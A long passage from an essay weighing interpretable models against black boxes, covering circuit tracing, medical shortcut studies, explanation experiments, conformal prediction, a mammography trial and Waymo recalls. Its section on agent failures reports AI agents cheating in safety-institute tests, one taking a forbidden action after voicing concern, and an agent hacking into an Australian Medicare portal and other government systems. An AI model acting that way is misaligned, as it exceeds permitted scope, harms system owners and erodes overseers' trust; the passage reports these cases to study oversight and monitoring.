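Most research on the internals of language models starts with a finished black box, and it can already connect particular behaviours to particular parts. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues trace the causes of a model's outputs through its ordinary neurons, without first re-expressing them with a sparse autoencoder. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model to mirror an ordinary one, and used it to change the ordinary model's internal record of a quotation mark, which made the other kind of mark much more likely. They also note that tools for tracing circuits in commercial models still can't fully explain what attention heads attend to. A traced circuit can also be wrong. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows that one such tool, applied to a toy model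 whose workings were known, can replace a chain of several steps with a sum of shortcuts, which gives the right outputs but hides the real mechanism. Researchers can therefore give partial accounts of behaviours they have chosen to study, but they can't list everything a large model might do or show that it will never do something dangerous.

### Rare failures of agents

That limit matters most for agents, which are language models that use tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks in many steps. An agent's errors can be more harmful than a classifier's wrong label, because an agent can delete files or break into a computer. It may do so only in unusual circumstances, since even a change of wording can alter a model's output.

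Suppose that one agent cheats in 1% of its test runs and another in 60%. Someone who watches five runs of the second agent will almost certainly see it cheat, but someone who watches 25 runs of the first has a 78% chance of seeing no cheating (0.99²⁵). If the first agent kept cheating at the same rate and a company ran it 100,000 times a day, it would cheat about 1,000 times a day. The cheating rate alone doesn't give the number of severe errors, which could be far smaller. Ordinary work may give the agent less opportunity to cheat than the tests did, and most cheating may do little harm.

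The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts a model as cheating when it acts outside the permitted scope of a test or breaks an explicit rule. AISI used another language model to read each agent's reasoning and actions, which requires no knowledge of the agent's internals. This monitor may miss some cases, so AISI treats its results as lower bounds. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes raised concerns about a forbidden action and then took it anyway. AISI warns that even if the rate of cheating stays the same, more capable models may cheat in ways that do more harm and are harder to detect.

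In a more serious incident in June 2026, an agent working on a health research task broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that the agent reached files that were not public. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) reports that it also reached three other government systems.

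The breach began on 18 June. OpenAI discovered it in mid-August while reviewing old training and test activity after a different incident, and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach began. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, described the direct effects as minor but the incident as "completely unacceptable". The same access could have done much more harm if the files had been more sensitive.

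OpenAI found the breach in its records of the agent's actions, about two months after it happened. Nobody appears to have published an explanation of why the agent broke in that is based on examining the model's internals. Such an explanation might help prevent another breach, but nobody could look for one until they knew that this breach had happened.

### The cost at each scale

Making an image classifier interpretable now often lowers its accuracy by no more than two percentage points, if people accept prototypes or concepts as an explanation. For language models with tens of millions of weights, restricting the design raises the loss by roughly 2% to 8%. Sparse models have much simpler circuits but need at least 100 times as much computing. The one substantial attempt at an interpretable model with eight billion weights scores about 6 points below its rivals on average, and about 20 points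 below the best of them after instruction training. Differences in data and computing account for an unknown part of these gaps. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of research on model internals, likewise finds that models built to be interpretable typically do worse on large, complex tasks.

No interpretable model rivals the most capable language models or the agents built on them. Even the models compared with Steerling in the table are far less capable than those that now write software and prove theorems. Rudin's answer to Hinton depends on someone building an interpretable model that is just as good. People have come close for sorting photographs of birds, but a company that wants an agent to spend a day working on its software has to use a black box or do without the agent.

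## Do explanations help people catch serious errors?

A company that has to use a black box can still investigate how it works before releasing it, and can show users a post hoc explanation with each output. A developer auditing a model has weeks, thousands of cases and the means to experiment on it, while a doctor deciding whether to believe one output has one patient and perhaps a few minutes. Explanations have helped developers find serious faults, but experiments on users are much less encouraging.

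### The asthma patients

Caruana's pneumonia example comes from a real project of the mid-1990s, described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). Researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. They scored each model by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random patient who died above a random survivor. On one set of records, a neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. On another, the network led by only about 0.02. The researchers decided that the network was too risky to use on patients despite its higher scores, and chose logistic regression.

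Their reason was that another program, trained on the same kind of data, had learned the rule that pneumonia patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that sent them home because of their low predicted risk would have withheld the treatment that kept the risk low.

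Testing on past records can't reveal this danger. Suppose 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care and 20% would die without it. A model that predicts a 5% risk of death matches the past records exactly. If a hospital relies on that prediction to send 1,000 such patients home, 200 die instead of 50.

The researchers knew several ways to correct the network's treatment of asthma, such as retraining it without asthma patients. They rejected the network because nobody could tell what else it had learned. For example, it might have rated pregnant women as low-risk for the same reason. They could correct the logistic regression by changing its weight on asthma.

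The researchers had found the network's fault by reading a different, rule-based model rather than by explaining the network itself. Anyone with a black box can also check a readable model, but will find only the patterns that the readable model has learned. Many years later, a GAM trained on pneumonia records also predicted a lower risk for patients with a history of chest pain or heart disease. Caruana believes the old network had learned these patterns too, and that nobody noticed because the rule-learning program had produced no rules about them.

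The 2015 comparison used records of 14,199 patients, of whom about 11% died.

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| GAM with ten pairs of inputs | 0.858 |
| GAM without pairs | 0.854 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 |
| Random forest | 0.846 |
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |

The differences are small, and the table includes no neural network. If the old network's lead of about 0.02 over logistic regression still held, the network would score around 0.86, about the same as the best GAM. So if the method had existed at the time, the project might have had a readable model without losing accuracy on these records.

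In his talk *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) pointed out that learning such patterns raises a model's test score. Correcting the asthma curve may therefore lower the score while making the model safer. He advises developers to keep suspicious inputs during training and edit their curves afterwards. If they removed asthma beforehand, the model could presumably learn the same effect through a related input such as wheezing, where it would be harder to spot.

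London, who defends accurate black boxes in medicine, denies that the model was biased. It correctly predicted the risk of death under standard care, and a hospital could use it to find patients who need more than standard care. It was unsuitable for deciding whom to admit, because that depends on what would happen to patients without hospital care, which the records didn't show. London adds that treatment affects the outcomes of all patients, not only those with asthma. He concludes that developers should work out which decisions their data can support.

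Caruana accepts much of this. In his slides, he calls the original model correct for actuarial uses such as health insurance, but says it needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments. They still disagree about how a hospital would discover the problem. Someone who thought carefully about the records might have guessed that treatment distorted the risks, but probably not that chest pain was one of the inputs affected. Reading the model put nobody at risk, whereas the most direct test, a trial that sent patients home based on its predictions, could kill some of them.

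London's argument is stronger against editing the model's curves to fix such errors. If treatment affects every patient's outcome, it may distort every curve, and correcting the few that look odd leaves any other distortions in place. A doctor knows that asthma should not lower a patient's risk, but can't tell from the records how much asthma should raise it. Editing the asthma curve makes the model less dangerous for patients with asthma, but doctors still can't rely on it to decide whom to admit.

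### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

A model takes a shortcut when it relies on something that correlates with the right answer in its training data but is unrelated to the task. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, 2018) looked for shortcuts using 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Radiologists had reported signs of pneumonia in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai but only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). A network trained on X-rays from both had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two sources, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

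The network could do well partly by recognising the hospital. A formula that did not use the X-rays and simply ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient scored 0.861. When Zech and colleagues tested the network on each hospital's patients separately, so that recognising the hospital no longer helped, it scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. Another network they trained to identify the hospital was right about more than 99.9% of the X-rays from these two hospitals.

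They then made heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. The maps showed that the network that identified hospitals had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. Covering the token would not have solved the problem, because on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

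Most of the evidence in this case came from testing, as LeCun would recommend. The researchers found the drop in performance by testing the network in Indiana, and confirmed the cause by changing the training data. When both hospitals in the training data had the same rate of pneumonia, the AUC was 0.739 at the hospitals the network was trained on and 0.732 in Indiana. When nearly all the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, the AUC was 0.899 at those hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. The heat maps helped show what the network could detect, but the researchers didn't need them to discover that something was wrong.

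Explanations helped more in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, by DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020). Several research groups had reported networks that detected COVID-19 accurately on chest X-rays. Their X-rays of infected patients came from one collection and those of uninfected patients from another, so a network could use any difference between the collections to tell the two groups apart. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks in the same way and found that the networks lost half of their performance on X-rays from other hospitals. Simpler models, including a logistic regression on features from a network, did no better.

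Heat maps often highlighted the edges of the image and the small markers that distinguish left from right, as well as the lungs. The researchers also trained a second kind of network to make X-rays of uninfected patients look infected, and it often changed the markers. To test whether the markers mattered, the researchers swapped them between an infected patient's X-ray and an uninfected patient's. This divided the infected patient's predicted odds of COVID-19 by about 280 and multiplied the uninfected patient's by about a million. Almost none of 1,000 random patches of the same size had as large an effect.

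Testing at another hospital might miss some of these shortcuts. The networks relied partly on how patients were positioned, which differed between infected and uninfected patients in both sets of data. A shortcut that also works at the second hospital does not lower the score there, but it can still make the model useless to a doctor, as with the network that partly detected drains instead of collapsed lungs. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that hospitals should require explainable AI before they use such models.

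Their results support this for audits. But they knew how other researchers had assembled the data, so they had some idea what to look for, and they tested their suspicions by altering images. A doctor who sees one heat map with a coloured patch over the shoulder can't do that, and may not know whether the patch is a warning.

### How faithful does an explanation have to be?

Rudin argues that post hoc explanations of a black box must be wrong, because an explanation that described everything the model computes would be equivalent to the model, and people could use it instead. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong in 10% of cases, and she concludes that people can trust neither the explanation nor the black box.

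An explanation can also predict a model's outputs well and still give the wrong reasons. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear formula to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in the formula, and accused COMPAS of depending on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin objects that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not use race. Age and criminal history are correlated with race, so including race could help a linear formula approximate a nonlinear calculation that doesn't include it.

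Heat maps have a different weakness. They show which parts of an image a network uses, but not how it uses them. Rudin shows a picture of a dog with two maps, one for the evidence that it is a Siberian husky and one for the evidence that it is a flute. The two maps look almost the same.

Rudin proves that a simple explanation cannot reproduce a complicated model everywhere, but a simple statement about the model can still be true. For example, the bank's statement to its applicant about a debt ratio of 40% is true if the bank has run the network at that ratio. Rudin suggests calling most explanations "summaries of predictions", which is a fair description, but a summary can be useful to someone who knows its limits.

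Those limits matter most for rare errors. Suppose a black box is right in 9,900 of 10,000 cases, and a simple explanatory model gives the same output as the black box in 9,000 of the 10,000. If the 1,000 disagreements are spread evenly across the cases, the explanatory model reproduces 90 of the black box's 100 errors. But the explanatory model probably captures the black box's ordinary pattern, and the black box may make its errors where it departs from that pattern. All 100 errors could then be among the disagreements, and the explanatory model would reproduce none of the errors that someone needed it to explain.

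A developer could run both models and start by reviewing the 1,000 cases where their outputs differ. She might find most of the errors this way with a tenth of the work. The comparison would not reveal cases like the COMPAS one, where two models may give the same output for different reasons.

Explanations can also be unstable, changing a lot when the case or the method changes slightly. The bank's method relies on altered copies of an application, so someone has to choose how much to alter them. Suppose the applicant's debt ratio is 45%, and the network's estimate of her risk stays flat until the ratio reaches 50%, then rises steeply. Testing ratios between 43% and 47% would suggest that debt doesn't matter, while testing ratios between 25% and 65% would suggest that it matters a great deal. Both answers describe the network correctly over the range tested, but the bank would give the applicant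 only one of them.

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, argue that post hoc explanations are useful even though they only approximate a model's reasoning. Scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false, and doctors rely on colleagues whose explanations may be no more faithful. In an experiment by Wang and Yin, explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change when its input changed. Hatherley and colleagues don't think explanations are enough on their own, so they also want doctors to be told about a system's reliability, training data and known weaknesses. They suggest combining several explanations to reduce the risk that one misleads.

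They acknowledge that an explanation can justify a decision without being a guide to action. Their example is a manager who says he is rejecting a proposal for lack of money but is really worried about his own position. Lack of money may be a good reason, but finding the money will not change his mind. Similarly, if the bank blames the refused borrower's debt ratio when the network was responding to something else, she might pay off her debt and be refused again.

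The comparison with science is only partly convincing. Physicists usually know where an idealisation breaks down because they have tested it, but a doctor who receives an explanation seldom knows where the explanation fails. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether an imperfect explanation helps her.

### Searching for an unknown shortcut

An auditor often doesn't know what fault to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested explanations in this situation by building shortcuts into networks. Using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, they added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They counted a network as flawed if adding the mark to other images made it choose that class more than 85% of the time.

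The researchers tried three kinds of explanation: heat maps, scores for how much a network relies on a concept someone has named, and lists of the training images that most influenced an output. All three could help confirm the fault when the researchers knew about the tag or stripes and had images containing them. Heat maps and concept scores did badly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it. None of the methods reliably revealed the fault when the researchers looked only at images without the mark. Heat maps also produced false alarms, often highlighting the tag for networks that did not depend on it.

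The researchers then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a network that identified dog breeds. About half of them had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), and some received a warning about possible shortcuts. The table gives median answers.

| Explanation | Sound network, no warning | Flawed network, no warning | Flawed network, with warning |
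|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method worked without a warning, because a median rating of 3 does not count as rejecting the network. That may be slightly too harsh for an audit, where a doubtful answer could be enough to make a company run more tests. People with heat maps or concept scores were less willing to recommend the flawed network than the sound one, while people with no explanation rated the two equally. But only people who had both a warning and concept scores clearly rejected the flawed network, and concept scores require someone to name the suspected concept first.

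*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It proposes a way to compare how well all kinds of explanation detect unknown shortcuts, and concludes that some may be effective.

A generalized additive model (GAM) has an advantage here because it displays a curve for every input, whether or not anyone suspects a problem. This is how people noticed the odd effect of chest pain. The advantage is much smaller for images.

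### Judging one output

Even a completely faithful explanation can make people worse at noticing errors. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a linear model. Some saw only the model's predictions, while others also saw its formula. The predictions were the same, so any difference in people's answers came from how the researchers presented the model.

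The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, which was reasonable for ordinary apartments in New York but far overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who could see the formula corrected this error less than those who couldn't. The same happened in a second experiment with 750 people and lower prices. A formula with only two inputs helped people guess what the model would predict, but it didn't help them notice when the prediction was unreasonable.

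Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers on the screen distracted people from the apartment itself. In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model, and the formula no longer made a significant difference. In the fourth, with 800 people, the formula again made them worse at correcting the error. When a message pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, people did better overall and the formula had no significant effect. The participants were members of the public with little at stake, so experts might behave differently.

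*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised study of 457 hospital clinicians. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They first worked without AI, then with predictions from a standard model for some patients and from a deliberately biased model for others. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps.

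| Help from AI | Clinicians' accuracy | Change from no AI, in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 |
| Standard model with heat maps | 77.4% | +4.4 |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heat maps | 63.9% | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased model, and this gain could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, and even the upper end would have made up less than two thirds of the loss from the biased model.

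In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith describe a biased model that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. To catch the error, a clinician would have had to notice that the highlighted area had nothing to do with pneumonia and conclude that the prediction was unreliable. Jabbour told Malcom and Smith that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it communicates.

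With AI, a hospital could record better diagnoses overall while its oldest patients received much worse ones. If the effects in the table held for a mixture of good and biased predictions, AI without heat maps would improve clinicians' overall accuracy as long as fewer than about 20% of its predictions were biased. With heat maps, the limit would be about 33%.

Other experiments have had better results. Hatherley and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Senoner and colleagues, in which radiologists identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately with heat maps than with a black box's output alone. They were more likely to follow correct predictions and to overrule wrong ones. The results may differ from those in Jabbour's study because these heat maps were easier to check. A radiologist can look at the spot marked as a lesion and see whether there is one, but if a heat map highlights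 bone density, she has to work out why a model would use that to diagnose pneumonia.

The gains are not consistent. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight of the studies it assessed (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% with both predictions and heat maps, but the increase from adding heat maps was not statistically significant. Another of the eight found that people understood and trusted one kind of explanation more than others, but its 118 participants were not experts. Hatherley and colleagues cite experiments in which explanations made people more likely to follow a machine uncritically, or made teams of people and AI perform worse. In one, people trusted uninformative explanations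 about as much as real ones.

Trust is a poor measure of whether people catch errors, and so is accuracy if the AI is always right. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but its participants received only correct advice. An explanation that persuades people to follow correct advice will make them more accurate, even if it would persuade them equally well to follow a mistake. To learn whether explanations protect patients, researchers have to include wrong advice, as Jabbour and colleagues did.

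### Why audits and single cases differ

When a model is right 99% of the time, someone who checks its outputs one by one will doubt many more correct outputs than wrong ones. Suppose a doctor checks 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. Very good explanations might lead her to doubt half of the wrong outputs and only 5% of the correct ones. She would then doubt 50 wrong outputs and 495 correct ones, so about nine in ten of her doubts would be mistaken. If she overruled the model every time she doubted it, errors would rise from 100 to at least 545.

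This could still be worthwhile if the 50 errors she prevented were severe and the 495 she added were trivial, but an explanation doesn't guarantee that. When she has a doubt, examining the patient again is usually safer than reversing the decision. If she has no time to do that, the explanation may not help much.

A mistaken suspicion does much less harm when a developer has it. If a heat map makes her suspect that the model relies on the markers on an X-ray, she can swap them on a thousand images and see whether the outputs change. She loses an afternoon if they don't, but if they do, she may be able to correct the fault for every future patient. She still can't treat explanations that reveal no problem as proof that the model is safe, because it may have a fault that she did not think of or that the method does not show.

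The evidence therefore supports using explanations in audits to find suspected problems that developers then test. For decisions about single cases, it supports explanations only where experiments with wrong model advice have shown that they help users with that task. The apartment experiments also suggest simpler measures, such as asking people for their own estimate first and warning them about unusual cases.

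Those experiments illustrate the difference between the two jobs. The researchers chose apartments with too many bathrooms because they could see from the formula that it would overprice them. Participants who saw the same formula were worse at correcting those errors than participants who saw only the predictions.

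## What can limit serious errors without an explanation?

A hospital can limit the harm from a model's wrong outputs even if it can't count on explanations to expose them. It can have the model pass uncertain cases to a doctor, run a trial that counts severe errors, watch for faults once the model is in use, or restrict what the model may do. None of these safeguards requires anyone to know how the model works. Rare errors that the model makes with high confidence are the hardest to guard against, because they seldom appear in tests and the model doesn't flag them as uncertain.

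### Letting the model decline cases

Most classifiers give a probability with each answer, and people often treat that probability as the model's confidence. In selective prediction, the model answers only when its confidence is above a threshold and passes the other cases to a person or another system. Suppose a hospital's black-box model is right in 9,900 of 10,000 cases, and ten of its 100 errors are severe. The table shows what might happen as the hospital raises the threshold.

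| Cases declined | Cases the model decides | Errors left | Error rate | Severe errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 100 | 1.00% | 10 |
| 500 | 9,500 | 50 | 0.53% | 9 |
| 1,000 | 9,000 | 30 | 0.33% | 8 |
| 2,000 | 8,000 | 16 | 0.20% | 8 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 8 | 0.16% | 8 |

Declining the 2,000 least certain cases removes 84 errors, including only two of the severe ones. Even if the model declines half of all cases, eight severe errors remain, because its confidence in those predictions was high. The method would work much better if most severe errors came with low confidence, but the hospital can only learn whether they do from severe errors it has already seen.

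Some severe errors are likely to be made with high confidence. A model that rates pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk may do so with high confidence, because the past records support that rating. An attacker can also raise a model's confidence in a wrong answer. In the earlier linear model with 10,000 pixels, shifting each pixel by 0.01 moved a healthy scan's score from −0.6 to 0.4. Shifting each by 0.02 would move it to 1.4, so the model would be more confident in the wrong answer than it had been in the right one.

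The main drawback is that doctors have to handle the declined cases, and they may also get them wrong. The model made 84 errors in the 2,000 cases, or 4.2%, so if doctors are wrong about more than 4.2% of them, passing them on increases the total number of errors.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers. It guarantees that

P(the true answer is in the set) ≥ 1 − a

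where a is an error rate that the hospital chooses, such as 1%. The usual method works with any black box:

1. Run the model on n cases that played no part in its training and whose true answers the hospital knows.
2. Give each case a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the true answer, so that a high score means the model did badly.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and find the one at position (n + 1)(1 − a), rounded up. Call it q.
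4. For a new patient, include every answer that would have a score of at most q.

With 999 past cases and a = 1%, q is the 990th lowest score. If the new patient is like the past ones, her score is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000, so the chance that it is no higher than q is 990 in 1,000. If q is 0.95, the set contains every diagnosis to which the model gives a probability of at least 5%. A patient for whom the model gives 97% for pneumonia, 2% for heart failure and 1% for chronic lung disease gets a set containing only pneumonia. If the figures are 60%, 30% and 10%, the set contains all three.

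The proof assumes that the past cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the cases was equally likely. A new scanner, a different mix of patients or an attacker can break this assumption.

Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is an average over cases. For example, the sets might miss the true answer in 20 of 9,800 common cases and 80 of 200 unusual ones. They would then contain the true answer 99% of the time overall, but only 60% of the time in unusual cases. The guarantee therefore does not apply to any particular patient. If the model is highly confident in a wrong diagnosis, her set contains only that diagnosis, and her doctor cannot distinguish it from a correct one.

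The hospital can run the procedure separately for each group of patients, if somebody has recorded which group each patient belongs to. But each group then needs enough cases of its own, and, as with the rule of three, guaranteeing a low error rate takes many cases. For an error rate of one in 10,000, step 3 needs at least 9,999 cases from each group. With fewer, the position is beyond the end of the list, and the hospital can keep the guarantee only by including every possible diagnosis.

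### A trial that counted missed cancers

London wanted hospitals to judge models by prospective trials, and breast screening now has a large one. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the main results of MASAI, which randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to two kinds of screening. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, a program first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest. The program also helped the radiologists look for cancers. This program, Transpara, relies on a convolutional neural network (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*), so it is a black box.

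The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that are diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of the last one, after screening did not detect them. This rate is close to a direct measure of severe errors, although some of these cancers may not have been visible at the screening. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening detected, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it cleared.

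| | Screening with AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the difference could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, p = 0.41). The researchers had aimed to rule out a 20% rise, and narrowly did. The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, screening also detected 29% more cancers in the AI group, with 44% less reading for radiologists.

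The trial is strong evidence for using a black box that nobody can explain, because it measured an outcome that matters to patients and included the radiologists' reactions to the program. But every mammogram was read by at least one radiologist, so the trial doesn't show that the network could safely work alone.

It also doesn't show that the network flags the cancers people miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* tested the program on past mammograms from Norway. With the version used in MASAI, 87.1% of the cancers that screening had detected received a score of 10, but only 45.0% of the interval cancers did. Under MASAI's rules, only one radiologist would have read the mammograms for the other 55% of interval cancers. A newer version raised the first figure to 93.5% and left the second almost unchanged at 44.5%. The network therefore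 often gave lower scores to the cancers that radiologists had missed, and improving its average performance did not help with them.

A trial like this is slow and expensive. The last women joined MASAI in December 2022, and the results on interval cancers appeared in January 2026. Hospitals that have since installed a newer version of the AI have to assume that it is at least as safe as the one tested. The trial also can't detect very rare faults. A fault that hid a cancer in one woman in 50,000 would have affected about one woman in the AI group.

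### Waymo's crashes and recalls

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has a very good average safety record but several recurring faults. Its newest peer-reviewed crash figures come from *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), in which Waymo's own researchers studied 56.7 million miles without a human driver. The study found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes than with human drivers, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

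Waymo has since used the same methods on 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. Its cars had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or about three crashes instead of 58. An outside study, IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), supports the general conclusion. It reports that over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people usually report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes.

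Waymo's figures cover only surface streets because it has driven too few freeway miles for a comparison. Its total mileage is close to the 275 million miles without a death that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but Waymo says this is still too few to detect a difference in deaths alone. The figures also count only crashes, so they leave out dangerous behaviour that didn't lead to one.

Four faults led to recalls between December 2025 and November 2026.

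| Fault | How it came to light | First response | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses | Company monitoring, television video and a school district's records | Software update | Further violations and a new federal inquiry |
| Driving into floodwater | One incident with an empty car | Limits on where and when cars drive | Waymo began work on a permanent remedy |
| Entering freeway construction zones | 13 entries in April and May 2026 | Freeway driving halted, then a software update | 11 more entries into closed lanes and a second halt |
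| Failing to stay stopped for police directing traffic | A collision | Software update | No recurrence reported by late November |

Waymo's filing with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), traces the school-bus fault to a change in how the software predicted what other road users would do. After a car stopped for a bus, the software could wrongly classify the car as blocking the bus, and the car would drive on to get out of the way. Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September 2025. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such cases, and finished updating all 3,067 vehicles on 17 November, 56 days after the first known case.

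Outsiders also noticed Waymo's cars illegally passing school buses. An Atlanta television station broadcast a video in September, and the Austin school district documented 19 cases, as Michigan Public (2025) reported. In one, a student was still in the road. The district reported five more cases in November after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). A year later, NHTSA began investigating whether the update had failed, because most of the violations came after it, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

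To write the update, the engineers had to know how some of the system's parts fit together, specifically that a prediction about the bus fed into a feature meant to keep the car from blocking other vehicles. The filing doesn't mention any study of what a neural network had learned.

The flood case shows that an explanation can be of little help. In April 2026 a Waymo car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove into it, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). A heat map that highlighted the water would have been faithful, but it might have reassured an engineer that the car could deal with floods. The same day, Waymo began keeping its cars off fast roads when and where the risk of flooding was high.

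The freeway fault was harder to remove. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software may have failed to recognise a construction zone or may have given priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo halted freeway driving, changed the software to address both possible causes, and began to resume on 25 June. But its cars entered closed lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November and three more times on 9 November (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). California banned the cars from its freeways on 11 November. The state regulator noted that three of the entries had happened despite earlier "corrective actions" (ABC News, *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents*, 2026). Waymo then stopped using freeways in its other cities too.

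Waymo could therefore stop these errors without understanding the software, by keeping its cars off certain roads. A lasting repair seems to require more understanding. The recurring faults suggest that Waymo's first account of the causes was incomplete, or that its updates did not fully address them.

None of this refutes the crash figures. The 11 autumn entries caused no collisions, and the injuries Waymo's cars avoided are a real benefit. But a car that drives at speed among road workers could kill several of them, and the danger would show up in the crash rate only afterwards.

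### Monitoring after release

Every fault in the table was discovered only after it had happened on a public road. Monitoring is therefore most useful when the first few errors do little harm, or when the company can act before a worse one happens. It can catch confident errors because it is based on actual outcomes rather than the model's own probabilities.

A company can reduce the number of errors by releasing new software to a few vehicles first. Suppose a release causes one dangerous error per 1,000 days of driving, and engineers notice the fault after five errors and take 14 days to correct it while the cars keep running. With 3,000 cars, there are three errors a day, so 42 more happen during the repair, for a total of 47. With 300 cars, only about four more happen during the repair, for a total of nine. But with 300 cars, the engineers would take about 17 days to notice the fault instead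 of two, and an update that makes the cars safer would also reach most of them later.

Monitors also need to know how much people use the system. If a fleet doubles in size, the number of incidents should roughly double even if the cars are no worse. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) found that the monthly number of incidents with autonomous vehicles rose very slightly while the number per million miles fell. Neither trend was statistically significant, and the two covered different periods. American companies have to report crashes but not miles. Among driverless car companies, only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for the others.

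Even when the mileage is known, someone has to judge which incidents are serious. The IIHS researchers read the reports of 736 crashes and judged that only 22% were serious enough for an ordinary driver to report to the police. Their paper, *Rise of the machines*, calls this method unsustainable as fleets grow.

Monitoring misses some errors and detects others late. A bank can count the borrowers who default, but it never learns which rejected applicants would have repaid. A hospital may not learn of a missed cancer for two years, and by then the same model may have read hundreds of thousands of scans.

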